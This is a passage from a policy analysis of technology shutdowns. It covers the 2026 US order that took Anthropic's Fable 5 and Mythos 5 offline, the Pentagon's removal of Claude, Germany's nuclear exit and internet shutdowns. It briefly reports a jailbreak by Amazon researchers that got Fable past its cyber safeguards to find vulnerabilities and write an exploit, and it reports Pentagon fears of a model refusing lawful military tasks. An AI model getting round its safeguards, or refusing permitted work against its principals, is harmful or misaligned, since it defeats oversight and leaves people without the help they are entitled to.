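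It is less clear how the harm would change over time. The first GitHub study found no significant effect in the days up to 11 April, which suggests that people adjusted quickly, but the block continued for more than two weeks after that. People usually find better workarounds as time passes. In a hospital, however, unread scans may pile up and the remaining staff may become exhausted, so a long stop could do much more harm than a short one would suggest.

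Both cases suggest that the cost of dismantling now (C0 in the two-period model) can be quite low while users still have alternatives. They provide almost no evidence about the cost of dismantling later (C1), once those alternatives have gone.

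## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that want to find flaws in their software before attackers do. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to both models. By about ten that night, Anthropic had cut off access to both for every customer, including Americans.

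### How the order came about

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, spent the launch week testing Fable. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a White House call about something else, and that officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about other companies' most capable models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

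Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. Nolan (2026) gives the same deadline in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also citing a source familiar with Anthropic. Both reports of the deadline come from the company's side. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has confirmed the demand. He wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

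The written order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, more than four hours after the call, and took effect at once. Some later summaries wrongly describe the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to obey it. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to get an individual licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person anywhere, or face criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

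The letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, points out that a customer can open an account with little more than an email address and hide their location with a VPN. The order also could not have stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner.

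On 26 June, Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

### What the government had to show

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends confidentially to a single company to tell it that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can do this immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes a letter covering every foreigner in the world as unprecedented.

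Commentators had to guess at the order's legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Just Security had described powers that concern weapons of mass destruction, but the letter cited two other provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The first is a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22, on exports that could serve the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

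Under the regulation, the government needed grounds for finding an unacceptable risk that the models would serve military intelligence in one of those countries. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, says Lutnick feared that such users could get hold of the models. But his letter did not explain what they could do with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic says it received the evidence only verbally, with no specific details in writing. It is also hard to see why a rule about hostile intelligence services should require a licence for a nurse in Manchester. The best answer is probably that someone in a friendly country could pass access on, but so could an American.

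The statute also requires public notice and consultation between agencies before the government identifies an emerging technology. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had completed both steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked who had tested the models, whether the department had measured competing models against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume.

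Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Lutnick's letter nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on one company.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export control law applies only if something is exported, and a person who types a question into Fable receives no copy of the model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three things that might count as the export.

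The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, are the clearest case for control under the law, because anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some of the company's foreign employees and hardly any customers. The law might also apply to individual answers, since it covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and detailed help with a cyberattack could qualify. That would justify blocking some answers, but the order also blocked harmless ones, such as help with a wedding speech.

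The third possibility is that access to the running model is itself an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the regulations treat access as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review doubts that chatting with a model counts as a release. In a 2016 rule, the Commerce Department said that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to it. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A Fable user sees even less of the technology than many cloud customers, because the model's weights, design and source code are hidden.

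The department could reply that access lets rivals copy the model through distillation, which means sending it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers that the rules exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a controlled release. The analogy is good but imperfect, since distillation may be much cheaper relative to what the copier gains.

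Congress seems to have thought existing law was inadequate. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter leaked, still found the order's legal framework plausible on its face. But he thought a ban on all foreign access needed much more justification than a control on weights. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because American courts have treated published code as protected speech.

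No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded the statute, but dropped the case once access returned. The department can therefore use the same legal theory against another company, whose rights would be as unclear as Anthropic's were.

### A narrow flaw or a dangerous model

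Sacks said the jailbreak allowed someone to operate a cyberweapon, which he considered plainly serious. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Herrera and Nolan, officials were also worried because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China, and the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. SK Telecom, the company named in some reports, denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A single source quoted by Semafor also claimed that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Semafor the White House never raised this claim in their talks about the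 jailbreak.

Anthropic argues that the flaw was narrow and exposed no unusual capability. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's method led Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

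Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and published them while preparing to sell shares to the public, but outsiders also supported the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, but she put her own reputation at risk by commenting publicly. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government has published no technical evidence to the contrary. Anthropic also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the shutdown, so its finding about the old safeguards would be awkward for the department if Anthropic's account is right.

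The public evidence on this particular flaw favours Anthropic, but it doesn't quite show that the order was unreasonable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two standards for controlling a model. Under the first, the government asks whether the model lets an adversary do more than other available tools do, and Anthropic's tests suggest that this jailbreak did not. Under the second, a sensitive capability is enough, whatever other tools can do. An official made the second kind of argument to Axios, saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. If one team found a minor way past Fable's safeguards within days, another might find a major one, and Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

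Hoefer notes that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument for preventing irreversible harm from cyberweapons could also justify withdrawing almost any frontier model, because nearly all can do something sensitive. Neither standard appeared in any published rule, and officials did not say which one they had applied. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year over a separate dispute, so some critics suspected retaliation, which Sacks denied.

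### Who lost access

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers working from Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that a company cannot regain the competitive ground it loses while a model is offline, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

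The order deprived cyber defenders of Mythos 5, a tool made for them. Glasswing partners on the American list of 26 June went without it for two weeks. Other partners, both American and foreign, waited longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating their access at the end of the month. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the order handicapped these defenders while attackers could still use other models, including Chinese ones with weaker safeguards.

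The order also applied to foreign governments, including allies such as the UK. Although it was issued in the name of safety, it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangers, in the middle of an evaluation. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

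Hardly anyone measured the harm. There is no obvious equivalent for June 2026 of the GitHub studies of Italy's ChatGPT block, and most of the evidence is complaints from people who had a reason to complain. Anthropic said the recalled model was "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but after three days that is more likely the number who could have used Fable than the number who had. The British MP Al Carns, who was arguing that Britain had lost its technological leadership, said that UK hospitals had been among the users, but Nolan reports no case of a patient being harmed.

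### Three days of Fable, and Opus 4.8 behind it

The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic kept its other models running, including Opus 4.8, its next most capable public model. By 9:59 pm on the Friday, programs calling the withdrawn models received an error message directing them to Opus 4.8, according to aicentral. Many programmers presumably fixed their programs in a few minutes. Legion's Canadian developers could also use Opus 4.8.

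Legion's complaint describes Fable as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). This is hard to believe, because Fable had been on sale for three days and Legion had built its product on Anthropic's earlier models, which still worked. Its argument about falling behind competitors is also weaker than it sounds, because they had lost Fable too.

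Dependence on Fable had barely begun, because it was available only from a Tuesday to a Friday. A hospital, for example, could not have dismissed its radiologists, let their skills fade and redesigned its night shift in that time. Like the withdrawals of ChatGPT in Italy and of GPT-4o, the shutdown therefore showed only the cost of stopping early (C0), which seems to have been modest for most users. Glasswing partners may be an exception, since they had worked with Mythos models since April.

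The fallback to Opus 4.8 also worked only because Lutnick's letter did not cover every Claude model. A backup from the same supplier helps when one model fails or a government bans it, but not when an order covers the whole company. A second American supplier would be better, but it would be subject to the same law. On 26 June, after officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the company released it only to a short list of government-approved partners.

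Few contracts cover a shutdown like this. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) explains that suppliers usually compensate customers for short outages and customers can usually cancel after very long ones, but an 18-day outage falls in between. The firm advises customers to make suppliers prove they have a substitute ready.

### The terms of the settlement

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington within two days, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Amodei then took a hands-off role to reduce friction, and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick addressed both of his later letters to Brown.

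The first letter, of 26 June, restored access to Mythos 5 for the listed American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the letter did not mention Fable. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. According to DW's summary of Lutnick's second letter, the company had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promises officials early access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

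Users paid for part of this. Anthropic admits that the new filter stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The legal justification Lutnick gave for the order was the danger from foreign military intelligence, but the settlement did little about it. Fable returned to users around the world, and Anthropic's announcement mentions no new check on nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that it was unclear what the company had changed to keep foreign nationals out. This suggests the licence requirement served mainly as leverage over how Anthropic releases its models. Such leverage may be desirable, and Amodei had argued that month for a government power to block dangerous models. But he had also asked for outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order included neither.

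The people who had lost access took no part in the talks. Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion and so was not neutral, points out that commercial customers received no notice and had no say, either when the controls began or when they ended. Allied governments could lobby but not negotiate, and members of Congress could only write letters. Anthropic represented all of these groups poorly because it wanted to list its shares, and Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A company in that position will accept terms that its users might have refused, such as a filter that interrupts their work.

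The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises, but he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the question of who may use frontier models has moved out of open politics and into national security. The settlement fits that description. It fixed the immediate problem for nearly everyone affected but left them just as exposed to another order.

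### Dependence on another country's kill switch

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, responded to the shutdown by comparing AI to electricity and warning that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Other French and British politicians made similar speeches, and many called for sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing power that a country controls itself. Rostoum argues in her CEPA article that allied governments that build their operations on American frontier models depend on something Washington can cut off alone, at once and without meaningful recourse.

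This is an unusual kind of lock-in, because foreigners cannot change who has the power to shut the model down. A British hospital could replace Claude with another model, but the strongest alternatives come from other American companies or from China, and British voters cannot remove an American commerce secretary. Developing a competitive model in Britain would take enormous numbers of chips and years of work. For now, leaving is difficult but possible, which is the mildest form of lock-in. Nobody abroad had come to need Fable after three days, but the politicians were worried about what could happen once their hospitals and tax offices did need such a model.

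America's commercial interests limit the danger somewhat. The R Street Institute wants the rest of the world to build on American AI and fears that orders like this one will drive customers away. Rozenshtein thought the government had reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole industry. These interests may well have helped to end the shutdown within weeks. But Britain still got no exemption during it, and in a war or a serious trade dispute they would limit the danger much less.

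That week, G7 leaders discussed ways to give trusted allies access to advanced American models, according to teiss' *Anthropic's Mythos shutdown highlights growing role of AI export controls*. Such an agreement would take few resources, but a later administration could abandon it. Allies' access was still not secure after the controls ended. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that in September Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to the model.

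A national model would protect a country from US shutdown orders, but it would leave the country's hospitals just as dependent on AI. It might also strengthen lock-in at home, since a government that has spent billions on its own model will be reluctant to give it up. A country could also run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Foreign governments could not shut it down, but it also could not be recalled if it turned out to be dangerous.

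The June order could therefore make it harder for societies to stop AI in the future. Anthropic could withdraw two models worldwide in under five hours because it alone ran the service and a single government could command it. If other countries respond by building their own models, each will be safer from an arbitrary American order, but a worldwide halt will need the consent of many more governments. Trained staff and conventional software would protect a hospital from such an order without making a worldwide halt harder, but the politicians who called for sovereign AI were mostly asking for more AI.

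## Removal by deadline: German nuclear power and the Pentagon's use of Claude

Germany's parliament first limited how long the country's nuclear power stations could run in 2002, and the last one closed 21 years later. In 2026, the US Department of Defense gave itself six months to remove Anthropic's model Claude from its systems, but the removal took a little over seven. By contrast, customers of Fable 5 had lost that model within hours of the government's order.

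Unlike a sudden stop, a phase-out lets people test a substitute while the old system still works, and the government can still change its mind. It also gives opponents time to sue, lobby or win an election. A hospital that expects the deadline to be postponed has little reason to start training radiologists, which can delay the substitute. A phase-out works best when people believe the deadline will hold, but these challenges may give them good reason to doubt it.

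### Three decisions in Germany

The 2002 law followed a deal between the plants' operators and a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. It banned new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. Municipal utilities complained because they had invested in their own power stations on the understanding that the reactors would close.

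The extension lasted about three months. After the Fukushima accident in Japan on 11 March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for a three-month review. An administrative court later found this order unlawful for the Biblis plant, partly because the authorities had not given its owner, RWE, a hearing. By then, parliament had replaced the order with a law. On 30 June 2011, it voted by 513 to 79 to close eight of the country's 17 reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

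Changing course became harder as that date approached. In 2010, an extension required only a parliamentary majority. By the time Russia cut off most of its gas deliveries in 2022, the operators of the last three reactors had planned for closure, and new fuel would have taken many months to obtain. Parliament let the reactors run for another three and a half months on their existing fuel, and they closed on 15 April 2023.

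So Germany's exit was partly sudden. The 2011 law gave the last nine reactors about four to twelve years' notice, but the first eight never restarted after it passed.

### Compensation for the operators

Three operators challenged the 2011 law, and on 6 December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld nearly all of it. The court held that parliament could respond to the public's changed view of nuclear risk even if Fukushima had revealed no new danger in German plants. It also held that the law was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants for itself.

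The court did require compensation for two kinds of loss. RWE and the Swedish company Vattenfall could no longer use all the electricity allowances the 2002 law had given them, and some operators had invested in their plants relying on the extension of December 2010. In 2020, the court rejected the government's first attempt at a compensation law as inadequate. The government settled in 2021 for about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million, with much smaller sums for EnBW and E.ON. The companies dropped their remaining lawsuits, including Vattenfall's claim before an international tribunal.

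A promise that parliament kept for three months was therefore enough to give investors a claim. This is the reliance argument in its strongest legal form. But it protected only companies that could cite a statute and document their spending, and people who breathed the smoke from the power stations that replaced the reactors received nothing.

### Deaths from replacement power

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost of that smoke. The researchers used hourly records of power plant operations to train a machine-learning model on how the plants' output varied with conditions such as demand. They then predicted how much each plant would have produced if the lost nuclear power had still been available. The estimated effect of the phase-out is the difference between this prediction and the plants' actual output.

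Coal-fired plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost output. The study estimates the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or roughly €40 to €100 per person in Germany. Most of this cost comes from a higher risk of death from local air pollution. Even at the lower estimate, the social cost of one year exceeded the compensation operators received for the entire phase-out.

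The best-known estimate of the deaths, about 1,100 a year, comes from the 2019 working paper, which put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. The published version gives a considerably lower cost, which should not be combined with the older death toll. Both versions estimate deaths from the known relationship between pollution and mortality, so nobody can identify which people would have lived if the reactors had stayed open.

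The 2002 law would have closed several of the oldest reactors within a few years anyway, so a comparison with a Germany that had no phase-out at all overstates the effect of the 2011 decision. The promise to give up nuclear power may also have helped build political support for wind and solar power. If the reactors had stayed, Germany might have built less of both and burned more coal than the comparison assumes. This is plausible but hard to test. Renewable sources grew from about 17% of German electricity consumption in 2010 to just over half in 2023, and much of that growth might have happened with the reactors still running. The European Union also caps carbon emissions from power stations, so some of the extra carbon dioxide from German coal may have displaced emissions elsewhere, but the cap does not protect people who live downwind of a coal plant from its air pollution.

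The closures also reduced the risk of accidents, a benefit to weigh against these costs. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out's benefits to exceed its costs. A rough calculation supports this conclusion. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and four of them, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, have melted down and released large amounts of radiation, which is one meltdown per 5,000 reactor-years. If each meltdown costs €200 billion, about what Japan's government expects to spend on all three at Fukushima, closing eight reactors avoids an expected loss of about €320 million a year. This is about a tenth of the study's lower figure.

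An accident near a large German city could cost far more than Fukushima. If it cost €2 trillion, the avoided loss would reach €3.2 billion, and the closures would roughly break even at the low end of the range. Someone who thinks a contaminated region is a different kind of loss from a financial one may also reject the calculation altogether. The benefit of avoiding a little more waste is smaller than it seems, because Germany needs a permanent store for decades of existing waste anyway.

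Few shutdowns have been decided more democratically than Germany's nuclear exit. Parliament debated it for a decade, passed it by a large majority and defended it successfully in the country's highest court. The exit still very probably caused deaths through added coal pollution. Some of these deaths happened abroad, because pollution drifts across borders and foreign plants burned more fuel to supply Germany's imports. *Europe's Dark Cloud* (2016), a report by environmental groups, attributed about 2,490 early deaths a year in other countries to German coal plants as a whole, and the phase-out would explain only some of them. Citizens of neighbouring countries had no vote on the exit, which exposed them to more pollution but also gave them some protection from German nuclear accidents.

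The order in which Germany closed its power plants mattered a good deal. It shut half its nuclear capacity when coal was the most readily available substitute, and did not pass a law to end coal power until 2020. Stopping a hospital's AI triage software when the only fallback is an older program that misses more strokes would be a similar mistake.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The conditions of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude could not yet handle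 autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command when it restricts lawful uses of a critical tool, according to a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Amodei answered that the limits covered broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. The Pentagon had a point, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic had one too, because a company that thinks its product will fail at a dangerous task is normally free not to sell it for that task.

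On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label in US law for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon later narrowed the ban to the use of Anthropic's products on defence contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

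### How hard Claude was to remove

Most civilian agencies got no transition. The agency that manages federal staff blocked Claude the same day. Three days later, the health department told employees to find out what depended on Claude and what could replace it. An organisation loses much of the benefit of a phase-out if it checks what depends on a system only after being ordered to stop using it.

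The armed forces had more to remove. Claude ran inside Maven, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, Maven's users fed satellite images and drone footage into Claude and other models to identify possible targets, and officials used the technology to write briefings for their superiors. CBS News reported that a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Neither report says how much Claude did in the nuclear systems, and the memo would apply to a model that summarises maintenance reports as well as to one that helps to plan a strike.

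Davies also let units apply to keep using Claude past the deadline for activities critical to national security "where no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). That condition is close to the definition of dependence, so the number of units that applied would be the best available measure of how dependent the Pentagon was, but the reports do not give it.

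Hegseth's six-month period would have ended on 27 August. Davies's first memo allowed 180 days from early March, but a second, almost identical memo restarted the count on 2 April, moving the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force did not issue its own one-page order until 21 May. The Air Force's research laboratory then gave contractors until 1 August to report every use of Anthropic's products and until 1 September to remove them. Reporting these uses was itself difficult, because a firm may not know that a program it bought from one supplier uses a model from another.

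The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Several people familiar with the matter had said staff were still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. The United States had gone to war with Iran a day after Hegseth set his deadline, and wartime is a bad time to replace an intelligence tool. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay suggested that such systems are not "plug and play".

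How much harm the removal did is much less clear than in Germany. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) points out that he was speaking as a contractor whose own platform had contained Claude, so he had good reason to say this. Analysts who lost a familiar tool in wartime might disagree, but they cannot easily say so in public. The slipping deadlines show that removal took work, but not that it harmed anyone.

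It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has stopped all use of Claude. When CNBC asked on 20 November whether it still used Claude, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer is narrower than the statement of 5 October.

### Two courts and two statutes

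Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, the day the original six months ran out. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The evidence for the supposed danger consisted of a four-page memo written after the first announcements. The government had suggested that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but by then nobody disputed that the company has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Lin also thought the officials' behaviour was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here."

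Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Her objection was to the penalties that went beyond that choice.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. The statute Lin applied requires a malicious motive, and the appeals court did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security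 Act of 2018 covers a risk whatever the supplier's motive. The dissenting judge thought that this act also required malice.

The majority's reading gives the government wide discretion. Any developer can train a model to refuse a task, and most do. A supplier that disagrees with the Pentagon about acceptable uses could therefore count as a security risk under the act without doing anything wrong. The military's concern is still real, because a model that refuses an order in combat could get soldiers killed.

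A single court loss was enough to keep Anthropic out of defence work. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins its challenge. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

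### Parliament and executive order

Germany ended nuclear power under a statute that named every reactor and its closing date. The Pentagon's removal of Claude began with two social media posts, and officials spent the following weeks working out what the posts meant. A vote in Congress would have taken longer, but someone would have had to say in advance which contracts the ban covered. The Philadelphia Inquirer editorial *The ‘secretary of war’ and a tech CEO shouldn’t be the only* argued that Congress should also set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leave them to a negotiation between Hegseth and Amodei.

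Germany paid companies whose lawful business it ended. The US government instead threatened Anthropic, whose business was also lawful, with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help with its own removal, although Amodei had repeatedly offered that help. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The court refused in April to suspend the designation, calling the possible loss a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The penalty did not cripple Anthropic, which went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, but it may have a greater effect on smaller suppliers. Suppliers that expect punishment rather than compensation have a reason not to warn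 the government how hard their products will be to remove.

Years of notice did not prevent the deaths in Germany, because the most damaging closures came first and without warning. Seven months was apparently enough for the Pentagon, because it could buy a close substitute. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. A government that wanted to replace Claude with trained analysts would have needed much longer. Neither case therefore supports a general figure for how much notice to give.

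The phase-out of Claude was also easier to reverse than Germany's, which would require rebuilding reactors. Civilian agencies quickly resumed using Claude. On 27 October, while the Pentagon's exclusion still stood, Anthropic and the government's purchasing agency announced a wider agreement to offer Claude to all three branches of government at a discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

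The Pentagon wanted control over the terms on which it used AI, and preventing long-term lock-in was not its aim. It ended up with more suppliers and the same reliance on the technology. Having several suppliers makes it easier to drop any one of them, but probably no easier to do without them all. If anything, Anthropic's side of the dispute was more relevant to lock-in, because its two conditions concerned automated force and the surveillance of citizens, where a permanent loss of control is easiest to imagine. But these were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, and the Pentagon could escape them by changing supplier. An act of Congress setting the same limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

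## Government internet shutdowns and the tests courts apply

People whose government cuts off the internet often have no substitute, whereas Germany replaced its reactors largely with coal power and imports, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models. Internet shutdowns are so frequent that they are the best-documented cases of states switching off infrastructure that whole populations depend on. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023.

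### What the count includes

The 313 cases range from nationwide blackouts to blocks on a single messaging app. Some are wartime attacks on telecommunications, and 18 came from outside the affected country, so the total overstates how often governments switched off their own networks. The total can also understate the disruption, because Access Now counts each exam period once. Iraq has six exam-related entries, but its authorities cut the connection 52 times during those periods. Countries also rank differently by duration. The Internet Society (2026) finds that China spent the most days under a shutdown between 2019 and 2025, although Rosson and Anthonio list only two Chinese cases for 2025.

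Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, followed by protests and political instability with 64. Governments ordered 12 around elections and 11 to prevent cheating in exams. Some shutdowns belong to more than one group. The usual official reasons are national security and public safety. Russian authorities have cited drone threats, an explanation that Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) treats with some suspicion. Governments often give no official reason. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, governments publicly acknowledged only 33% of the protest-related shutdowns.

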